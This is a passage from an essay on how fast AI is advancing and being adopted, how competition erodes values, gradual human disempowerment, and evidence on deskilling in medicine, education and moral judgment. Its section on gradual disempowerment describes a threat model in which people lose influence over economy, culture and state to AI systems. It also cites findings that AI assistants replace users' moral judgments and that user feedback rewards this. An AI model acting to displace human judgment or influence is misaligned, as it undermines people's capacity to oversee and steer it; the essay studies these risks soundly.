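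Statisticians have found faults in the measure, but none removes the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so this flat stretch cannot explain the growth in their horizons after that. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

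It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on research tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of gap between method and useful product, and it appeared even in companies with strong reasons to close it.

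MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends more on whether AI speeds up research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

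Lifland and his coauthors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did. But he thinks progress is far from certain to keep accelerating after that, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

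So the mechanism that MacAskill and Moorhouse described in 2025 has begun to operate, at least in AI research. A doubling in one field is still much less than a tenfold rise across all technology, which would also require testing new drugs on patients and building factories for new machines.

### How fast people are taking it up

Gallup, a polling company, has asked American employees about AI since 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the starting figure. Later results appear in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The most recent results are on Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

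| Survey | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | – | – |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who used AI at all rose by eight percentage points from 45 percent. A share that starts that high can't grow eightfold, so this increase isn't directly comparable with the growth in METR's horizons. Daily use could have grown several times over, but it rose only from 10 to 16 percent.

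Much of the use is also shallow. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees in organizations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, while 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, and most notice no change in how much they collaborate. That is mildly reassuring about working relationships, though people don't always notice gradual changes in their own habits.

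These figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In slides on their essay, Narayanan noted that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. More recently, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI for their jobs even once a month. The 9 percent who said it saved them eight hours or more a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An average hides how fast the change has been for that small group.

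AI adoption is slow compared with the growth in METR's horizons but fast compared with the adoption of earlier technologies. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. For value loss, the relevant comparison is with the time people need to judge what they are adopting. In Gallup's figures, use at work rose from 21 to 53 percent of employees in about three years, while the lawmakers Ogburn described took forty years to deal with injuries that anyone could see. Gallup's figures cover only paid work, so they can't show how fast AI is entering homes and friendships.

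AI doesn't yet seem able to judge new technology well enough to help people keep up. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at designing evaluations, from clearly below the bar a year earlier to borderline now. But companies can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, and a computer can't check whether an AI tutor has made childhood poorer. For now, AI probably speeds up the arrival of new technology more than it speeds up the work of assessing it.

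### Speed or direction

One might reply that direction matters more than speed. A tutor that gives hints and lets pupils struggle could reach every school in a month without doing harm. If it handed over answers instead, spreading it over thirty years rather than three could delay the damage without reducing it.

This is right about some losses. If factory furniture costs a tenth as much as furniture made by hand, most joiners will lose their customers and the craft will shrink to a luxury or a hobby, whether the change takes five years or fifty. But the speed of the change does affect what happens to the joiners themselves. Suppose that a career lasts forty years and that joiners' ages are evenly spread. If the trade declines over forty years, everyone now in it can work until retirement, and the trade shrinks only because no one new joins. If it declines over five years, only one in eight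 can work until retirement.

Speed matters most for losses that people would have prevented if they had known about them early enough. If schools adopt the answer-giving tutor over fifteen years, the first pupils to use it will grow up while many classrooms still work the old way. Researchers can compare the two groups, and some teachers will still know how to teach without the tutor. If every school adopts it within two years, researchers will soon have no pupils taught without it for comparison. Choosing a better direction therefore also takes time, because someone first has to find out that the hint-giving tutor is better.

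A slower pace gives people longer to judge a technology, but they may simply use that time to get used to it. When something disappears within five years, nearly every adult remembers life with it and can say whether they miss it, whereas if it fades over sixty years, few people have known life both with and without it.

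## Competition: why those who want to slow down cannot

A head teacher who shares the worries about AI tutors may still buy one, because a school that holds back may fall behind its neighbors. If parents choose schools by test results, the school may then lose pupils and the money that comes with them.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, arrived at the idea of value erosion from a more familiar worry, that companies or countries racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety. He then generalized it, since safety is only one of many goods that can get in the way of winning. Value erosion has three parts:

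- There is a contest, in which one side gains by doing better than another.
- There is a trade-off, because some good uses up time, money or attention that could help a side to win.
- The pressure to win is strong enough that people give up some of that good.

Dafoe suggested that global economic competition could already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. Dafoe's later Oxford handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. His argument follows the logic of value erosion, since it would have the United States give up a more competitive market at home to keep up with rivals abroad. But as the head of a dominant company, Zuckerberg had his own reasons to argue this way, so the notes are poor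 evidence that the trade-off was real.

In an online discussion of the 2020 essay, Dafoe defined competitive pressure as a slope, the amount by which extra investment raises one side's chance of winning while the other side's investment stays the same. The slope is flat if the winner is drawn at random, or if one side is so far ahead that effort makes no difference. It is steep when the two sides are evenly matched and effort reliably improves performance. Dafoe expects a steeper slope to make some contestants drop out and the rest put more into winning and less into everything else.

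### How much contestants give up

Economists have a standard model of such contests, which goes back to Gordon Tullock. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as if both were buying raffle tickets. Suppose two schools compete for a grant by turning lessons on hard problems into test practice. Each would give up at most 100 of these lessons to be certain of the grant, so the prize is worth 100. If one school gives up *x* lessons and its rival gives up *y*, the first school can expect to gain:

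100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

If the rival gives up 25 lessons, the school does best by giving up 25 as well. Its even chance of winning the prize is worth 50 lessons, so it comes out 25 ahead. Giving up 35 would raise its chance to 58 percent but leave it only about 23 ahead, and giving up 15 would leave it 22.5 ahead. At 25, giving up one more lesson adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth exactly one lesson. Both schools giving up 25 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

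Together the schools give up 50 lessons, half the value of the prize, for the same chances they would have had by keeping every lesson and tossing a coin. Both would do better if they agreed to give up only 5 each, since each could then expect a net gain worth 45 lessons. But a school that secretly gave up 17 would win 77 percent of the time and could expect about 60, while the school that kept its word could expect about 18. So even if both head teachers want to slow down, neither can safely do so without some assurance that the other will too.

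With *n* equal contestants, the total they give up is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize.

| Contestants | Each gives up | All give up together | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of contestants grows, each one gives up less, but the total rises. With ten schools, each one's loss is fairly small and so easier to overlook, even though together they give up nearly as much as the prize is worth.

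In a raffle, a school that gives up twice as many lessons as its rival is only twice as likely to win. Tullock's model can increase the advantage of spending more by raising each side's spending to a power, *R*. If *R* is 2, the school that gives up twice as many lessons is four times as likely to win. Two equal schools then give up 50 lessons each, so their combined spending equals the value of the prize. In *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) studied contests with higher values of *R*, in which contestants have to vary their spending at random. They proved that in equilibrium the contestants' combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average. Dickson et al. note that it can still do so in individual contests.

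The steepest contest is an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder is certain to win and everybody pays their bid. Dafoe uses it as a first model of a race between great powers. He cites one result that each of two players spends, on average, one third of the prize's expected value, and another that the two players in a contest together spend 50 percent of the prize's value.

| Two-player contest for a prize worth 100 on average | Each spends, on average | Both spend together |
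|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 25 | 50 |
| All-pay auction, each side knows only its own valuation | 33 | 67 |
| All-pay auction, both know the prize is worth 100 to each | 50 | 100 |

The one-third result assumes that each side's valuation is private, independent of the other's, and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, here 200. Contestants who value the prize little then bid little, and those who value it highly can expect some profit. If both sides instead know that each values the prize at 100, either could beat a predictable bid below 100 by bidding slightly more, so each picks a bid at random between 0 and 100. Their combined bids equal the prize's value on average and exceed it half the time.

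Dafoe applies the one-third result to nuclear risk. Suppose a leader thinks that winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it. Dafoe concludes that this leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war in order to race. But one third is an average, and a leader who valued winning more would accept a greater risk.

People in experiments often do worse than these models predict. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests* cites many laboratory studies in which contestants overspent. Dafoe thinks a real race between great powers could also go worse than the models predict. Leaders may be facing this kind of contest for the first time, may not see how much risk the other side is taking, and may each believe they are the careful one.

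He adds that leaders may be overconfident, but the effect of that is less clear. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence can reduce effort. If both schools in the raffle wrongly believe that each lesson they give up counts double, each gives up about 22 instead of 25. Both think they are already ahead, so each expects to gain less from giving up another lesson.

### Which goods they give up

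The models predict how much contestants give up but not which values they give up. The numbers would be the same whether the schools gave up music, sleep or money. If the grant went to the school whose pupils did best on unfamiliar problems, competition would lead schools to add lessons on hard problems. The models also count all spending as waste, whereas competing for customers often leads firms to make better or cheaper products.

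A critic in the online discussion made a similar objection, that competition can make products safer because buyers often pay extra for safety, for example in cars and baby products. The critic did not think privacy was a good example either, since governments had taken some of it without much competitive pressure and consumers had voluntarily given up more of it for better or cheaper services. The critic agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe AI also harms people who neither built nor bought it.

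Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than the safety of a product's buyers. A company will invest in safety that helps it win, but competition erodes the safety that does nothing for performance. He also argued that harm to outsiders makes the problem worse but isn't necessary for it. In an all-pay auction, each side pays only its own bid, yet both use up resources because whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's.

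Another participant pointed out that carmakers took decades to fit seat belts as standard. The critic answered that when Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of buyers chose them. In that case the manufacturers were following their customers' wishes.

Dafoe's reply makes the theory more plausible but narrower. The theory now predicts the loss only of things that do not help anyone win, and identifying them requires studying each contest. An employer has a reason to encourage colleagues to get along, for example, but much less reason to care whether they stay friends after one leaves. The critic's point about privacy also matters, because if people would still accept the bargain after thinking it over, they have given something up without suffering a value loss.

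### When the winners multiply

Competition can also change who competes, even if no contestant's values change. Suppose one of the two schools cares twice as much about each lesson as the other. It will give up 11 lessons while its rival gives up 22, and it will win only a third of the time. If the winner of each grant opens another school, schools that care less about hard problems will gradually become more common.

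*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, extends this reasoning to the far future. It contrasts beings who spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as humor, love, art and dancing, with beings who put everything into survival and expansion. Bostrom suggested that activities like dancing and joking were useful in the past partly because they showed off a person's health or intelligence. Future minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities, and these activities would then use up resources without giving any competitive advantage. In his most extreme scenario, minds hand over so much of their thinking to efficient unconscious programs that eventually no one is left to enjoy anything. He thought that avoiding such outcomes might require a single world authority able to restrain competition. Such an authority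 could become tyrannical.

A group can fall behind economically and still keep what it values. Two groups might start equally rich, with one reinvesting heavily and growing by 5 percent a year while the other spends more on music and grows by 4 percent. After 200 years the second group would hold only about 13 percent of their combined wealth, but it would be about 2,500 times richer than when it began and could still afford its music. It would be in danger only if the faster-growing group could seize its property, outbid it for something scarce such as land, or change the laws that protect it.

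Dafoe thinks something like this has happened many times. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt new technologies. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. His clearest example is Tokugawa Japan, which gave up firearms until American warships arrived in 1853.

His other example is British electricity. Small power plants under local control suited British ideas of democracy, according to the historian Thomas Hughes, but they became too expensive and a national grid replaced them. Dafoe places the change in the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid, so the cost of power probably mattered more than the war.

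*Technological Change and the International System* examines two centuries of data and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated and states competed more. This supports Dafoe's claim that competition pushes people to adopt technology, though it doesn't show that they lost anything valuable by doing so. Dafoe also acknowledges that military competition has declined a great deal.

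### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems currently give people a fair amount of what they want, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and pass on ideas. The researchers believe this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

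Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Most people have money to spend because their work is useful, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. If competition leads companies to replace most workers with AI, as in Critch and Russell's story, less money will reach people, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

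Culture also needs people to carry it, so a custom or belief that badly damaged its community often disappeared with it. This has set a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems produce, select and spread much of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could keep spreading without benefiting the people it reaches.

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues describe them as more independent of what citizens want. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines to keep order could end up in a similar position.

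These systems may fail to correct one another. Voters could make the government protect workers, but companies can also influence voters and the government. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. Corrections can also move a problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things after their wages disappear, but they then depend on the government for that income, while the government depends less on them. And if one country limits AI to protect its citizens' influence, it may fall behind countries that do not, so governments are in the same position as the two schools.

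Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

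This is mainly an argument about losing power, which is different from value loss. Either could happen alone, since people could lose influence over their government but keep their friends, or lose the love of learning while their elections still work well. If both happened together, people who noticed that something precious was disappearing would have fewer ways to bring it back. The argument is also a forecast based on incentives and supported mainly by historical comparisons, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for measuring how much influence people are losing.

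### Why the past may be a poor guide

The obvious objection is that technology and competition have mostly been good for people. Over the past two centuries, people in industrial countries became richer, healthier and freer while their companies and governments competed hard. They also gained leisure, which one might expect competition to reduce. In the leading industrial economies, annual working hours per worker fell by more than a third between 1870 and 2000.

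Dafoe replies that the longer record is less encouraging, since people's lives did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. He also suggests that the gains of the past two centuries may have depended on a condition that AI could remove: human labor and industrial machinery were complements, each making the other more valuable. A crane is useless without an operator, who can do far more with it than a laborer can with a rope. Later, knowledge-based economies needed educated people who were free to think and move. Countries that treated their citizens well therefore tended to become richer and stronger, so competition favored things that people wanted anyway.

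If AI can substitute for most human labor, companies would have less reason to pay people, and governments would have less reason to educate them or seek their support. Carvalho (2025) similarly argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that capable AI and robots could end the mutual dependence of capital and labor, leaving the rich with little reason to support public education or a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

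Carvalho also draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who concluded from a long history of inventions that new technology does not automatically raise wages. The effect depends on whether the technology complements workers and whether workers have the power to bargain and strike. Unions and laws helped to shorten working hours, for example. A legal limit on hours works like an enforced version of the agreement between the two schools. It binds every employer, so none loses business to a competitor by obeying it.

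If institutions produced part of the gains, some gains might last after human labor has lost much of its economic value. But those institutions could also weaken, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers.

Labor complementarity explains the spread of schooling well, and perhaps that of political rights, but it explains less about most of the things on Omohundro's list. Companies never needed their workers to write poetry or have close friendships. People did these things because they enjoyed them and had some free time, and they could keep doing them in a world where human work is worth very little, if they still have an income and somewhere to live. The love of learning is more at risk, since schools and employers have encouraged it partly for economic reasons.

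### Public resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios underestimate how strongly people would fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. In his view, they leave out negative feedback, which works against a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. In politics, negative feedback includes protests, strikes, boycotts and new laws.

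His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. The machines spread anyway, so the examples are better evidence that people resist harmful changes than that resistance succeeds.

Jedlička also mentions the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which is more encouraging. The contract that ended it barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. Because it covered all the major studios, none had to worry that complying would put it at a disadvantage to the others. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers were.

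Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and people within each will react differently. Some will become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and oppose it more strongly. Fear of very powerful AI might even change politics enough to redirect AI development before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, the point at which some expect AI progress to accelerate out of control.

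Kulveit and colleagues consider countermeasures such as taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more economic value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They also warn that AI could help governments predict and suppress protests. Jedlička is right that they say little about who would campaign for restrictions or how a serious political conflict might end. But differences between countries could speed the process up rather than slow it down, if the countries with the fewest restrictions gained an economic or military advantage over the rest.

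Jedlička doesn't claim to predict what will happen. He accepts that a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it, and that a government could suppress the unrest and emerge stronger.

People are also more likely to resist some losses than others. The Luddites knew their livelihoods were at risk and could find the machines responsible. Hollywood writers had a union and employers to negotiate with. If people gradually see less of their friends because they spend more evenings with an AI companion, they may not connect the two, and there is no employer to strike against. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger for the loss of jobs and political power than for the less noticeable losses that Omohundro feared.

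## Skills and judgement that fade when machines do the task

When a school or company adopts a machine because its rivals have, its people get less practice at the tasks the machine takes over. Omohundro assumes that people can lose something valuable as a result. This is easiest to check with skills, because researchers can take the machine away and measure what people can still do.

### How a skill fades without anyone noticing

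People keep most skills by using them. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone uses an outside aid to save mental effort, for example by writing a list instead of remembering it. The aid usually improves the result, but it also takes away practice, so the person may do worse without it.

The loss of skill is hard to notice while the machine works. Suppose an accountant catches 90 of every 100 errors in her firm's books. She then gets software that catches 95 and works on 99 days out of 100. After five years without practice, she would catch only 60 on her own. The firm's average would still be nearly 95, up from 90, and no one could tell from its records that her own ability had fallen by a third. The firm may still be better off overall, depending on how much harm the missed errors do when the software fails and whether a colleague can step in.

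A trainee who joins the firm that year may never learn to catch errors. "Deskilling" usually covers both losing a skill and never developing it, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the word only for the loss and calls the failure to develop a skill "never-skilling". The accountant remembers how she used to check the books and could probably recover some of her skill with practice, while the trainee has no skill to recover and no earlier results that would reveal a decline.

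### Experienced doctors and AI assistance

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspicious spots on the screen, but it ran only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. All 19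 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

On days when the software was running, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. Comparing only days with and without the software would suggest that AI raised detection by about three percentage points, although detection was lower than before on both. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier randomized trials overstated the benefits of AI for this reason.

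But the doctors' working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without AI. The two centers with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, so part of the decline may be unusually good results returning to normal. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters in the journal.

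A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was reliably better or worse than at the start.

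They suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any skill the Norwegians lost may have returned. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the software, and removing a tool has little effect on people who never relied on it.

The two results are also closer than they look. Although they use different measures, both are consistent with a modest loss of skill. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after AI was introduced, with a margin of error from 11 to 47 percent lower. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower, with a margin of error from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher.

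Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal. But the doctors may also have improved with experience during that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study is a reason to run better trials, but it only weakly supports any general claim that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

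### Learners who never acquire the skill

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned who gets AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial in a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practiced with ordinary GPT-4, some with a GPT-4 tutor designed with teachers' advice, and the rest without AI.

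*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the control group while practicing but 17 percent worse on an exam without it. The tutor version almost eliminated the harm, but its users did not learn more than students without AI, despite having more help, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026). The trial took place in one school in 2023, used a model that is now old, and covered only a small part of a year's mathematics.

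*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of the three trials that Chin and colleagues describe, in which some people suddenly lost their AI assistant. Liu and colleagues recruited American adults online, used the last three problems as the test, and let everyone skip problems so they could measure persistence.

| Trial | People analyzed | Correct on the final problems (AI group / control group) | Skipped (AI group / control group) |
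|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by asking the assistant for answers. In the second trial they tested everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance in that trial, so the evidence that people give up more easily is less consistent than the evidence that they do worse.

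How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may already have been more interested in learning.

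Liu and colleagues think that getting answers in seconds changes how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels more tiresome and asking again becomes more tempting. If they are right, offloading affects motivation as well as ability. Their trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they can't show the extent of this effect. The participants also earned the same whatever they answered and had no particular reason to get better at fractions.

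*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial with 52 professional programmers, who had more reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin asked them to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who'd had the assistant weren't significantly faster at the tasks and scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, although a gap of 4.15 points is only about 15 percentage points.

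Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to see what participants had done differently. The four who let the assistant write all the code finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took about 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and because the quiz came straight after the tasks, the trial can't show what anyone remembered a month later.

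Advice to practice without AI may have little effect when the assistant is one click away. In an early pilot, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Prompting people to reflect may work better. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 558 people, feedback meant to help them judge their own thinking made them ask the AI for complete answers less often.

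Other trials have found gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 759 secondary school students in Nigeria either practiced English with a chatbot or had no AI. The chatbot group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile, and also did better on the school's regular exam. In a university physics course, a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than classes built around active learning, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*. AI can therefore add practice, as when a student in Nigeria talks to a chatbot in English, or remove it, as when a student asks for the answer to a fraction problem.

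Most of these trials lasted hours or weeks. For longer periods, researchers have to rely on records of what people chose to do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except those who had reached the elite international contests. One explanation is that the elite contests ban AI, so people who let it replace their practice rarely qualify. Such records can't rule out that some users turned to AI because they were already losing interest.

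### Handing over moral judgment

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to moral character. She drew on Aristotle's view that people learn to judge well by making moral decisions, much as they learn a craft by working at it. If machines take over enough of these decisions, people may have too little practice to gain the moral skills on which practical wisdom depends. Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. She thought technology could also strengthen moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not pushing it in that direction.

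Suppose a head teacher asks an AI system to decide who was at fault whenever two pupils quarrel. Its verdicts may be fair, even fairer than hers. But she no longer has to hear both sides, notice what each child leaves out, or apologize when she gets it wrong. When a parent later brings her a case the system has not seen, she may be less able to handle it.

People do hand over judgments of this kind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the chance that it would do one of three things:

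- It could leave the user with false beliefs about reality.
- It could replace the user's own moral judgments.
- It could lead the user to hand over actions that ought to express the user's values.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That rate includes conversations about software, which made up about 40 percent of the total and offered little opportunity for such cases. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds.

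In the severe moral cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they rarely questioned the verdict. Other users asked for the exact words to send to someone they were attracted to, sent them, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it and told Claude that the message "wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that relied on this feedback to improve its assistant could unintentionally make the problem worse.

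These results show people passing up practice at moral judgment, but they don't show that their judgment gets worse. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations, so they couldn't compare how the same person made decisions before and after a year of asking Claude. They detected no one who had adopted a moral judgment at odds with their own values, but they could have detected this only if the person said so in the same conversation. Asking for a verdict can also be a sensible way to get a second opinion. The ratings are fairly rough, too. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

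Vallor's claim therefore remains largely untested. Researchers could test it directly by giving half of a group of new head teachers an AI adviser for a year, then asking all of them to decide unfamiliar cases alone. The answers would be hard to score, because a laboratory can confirm an adenoma, but reasonable people disagree about how to treat a pupil who lied to protect a friend. Researchers could still measure whether each teacher noticed everyone's interests and gave consistent reasons.

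### Skills that people were right to drop

People have abandoned many skills without regret. Most adults now use a calculator for sums that their grandparents did in their heads, and few wish they didn't. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about navigating by the stars now that sailors have GPS, and Chin and colleagues make one about lighting fires with sticks. Calculators also did less damage in schools than critics feared. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade.

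In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that much of what people call deskilling is "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. They compared this to the use of calculators and autopilot, and thought it became unsafe only when institutions failed to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

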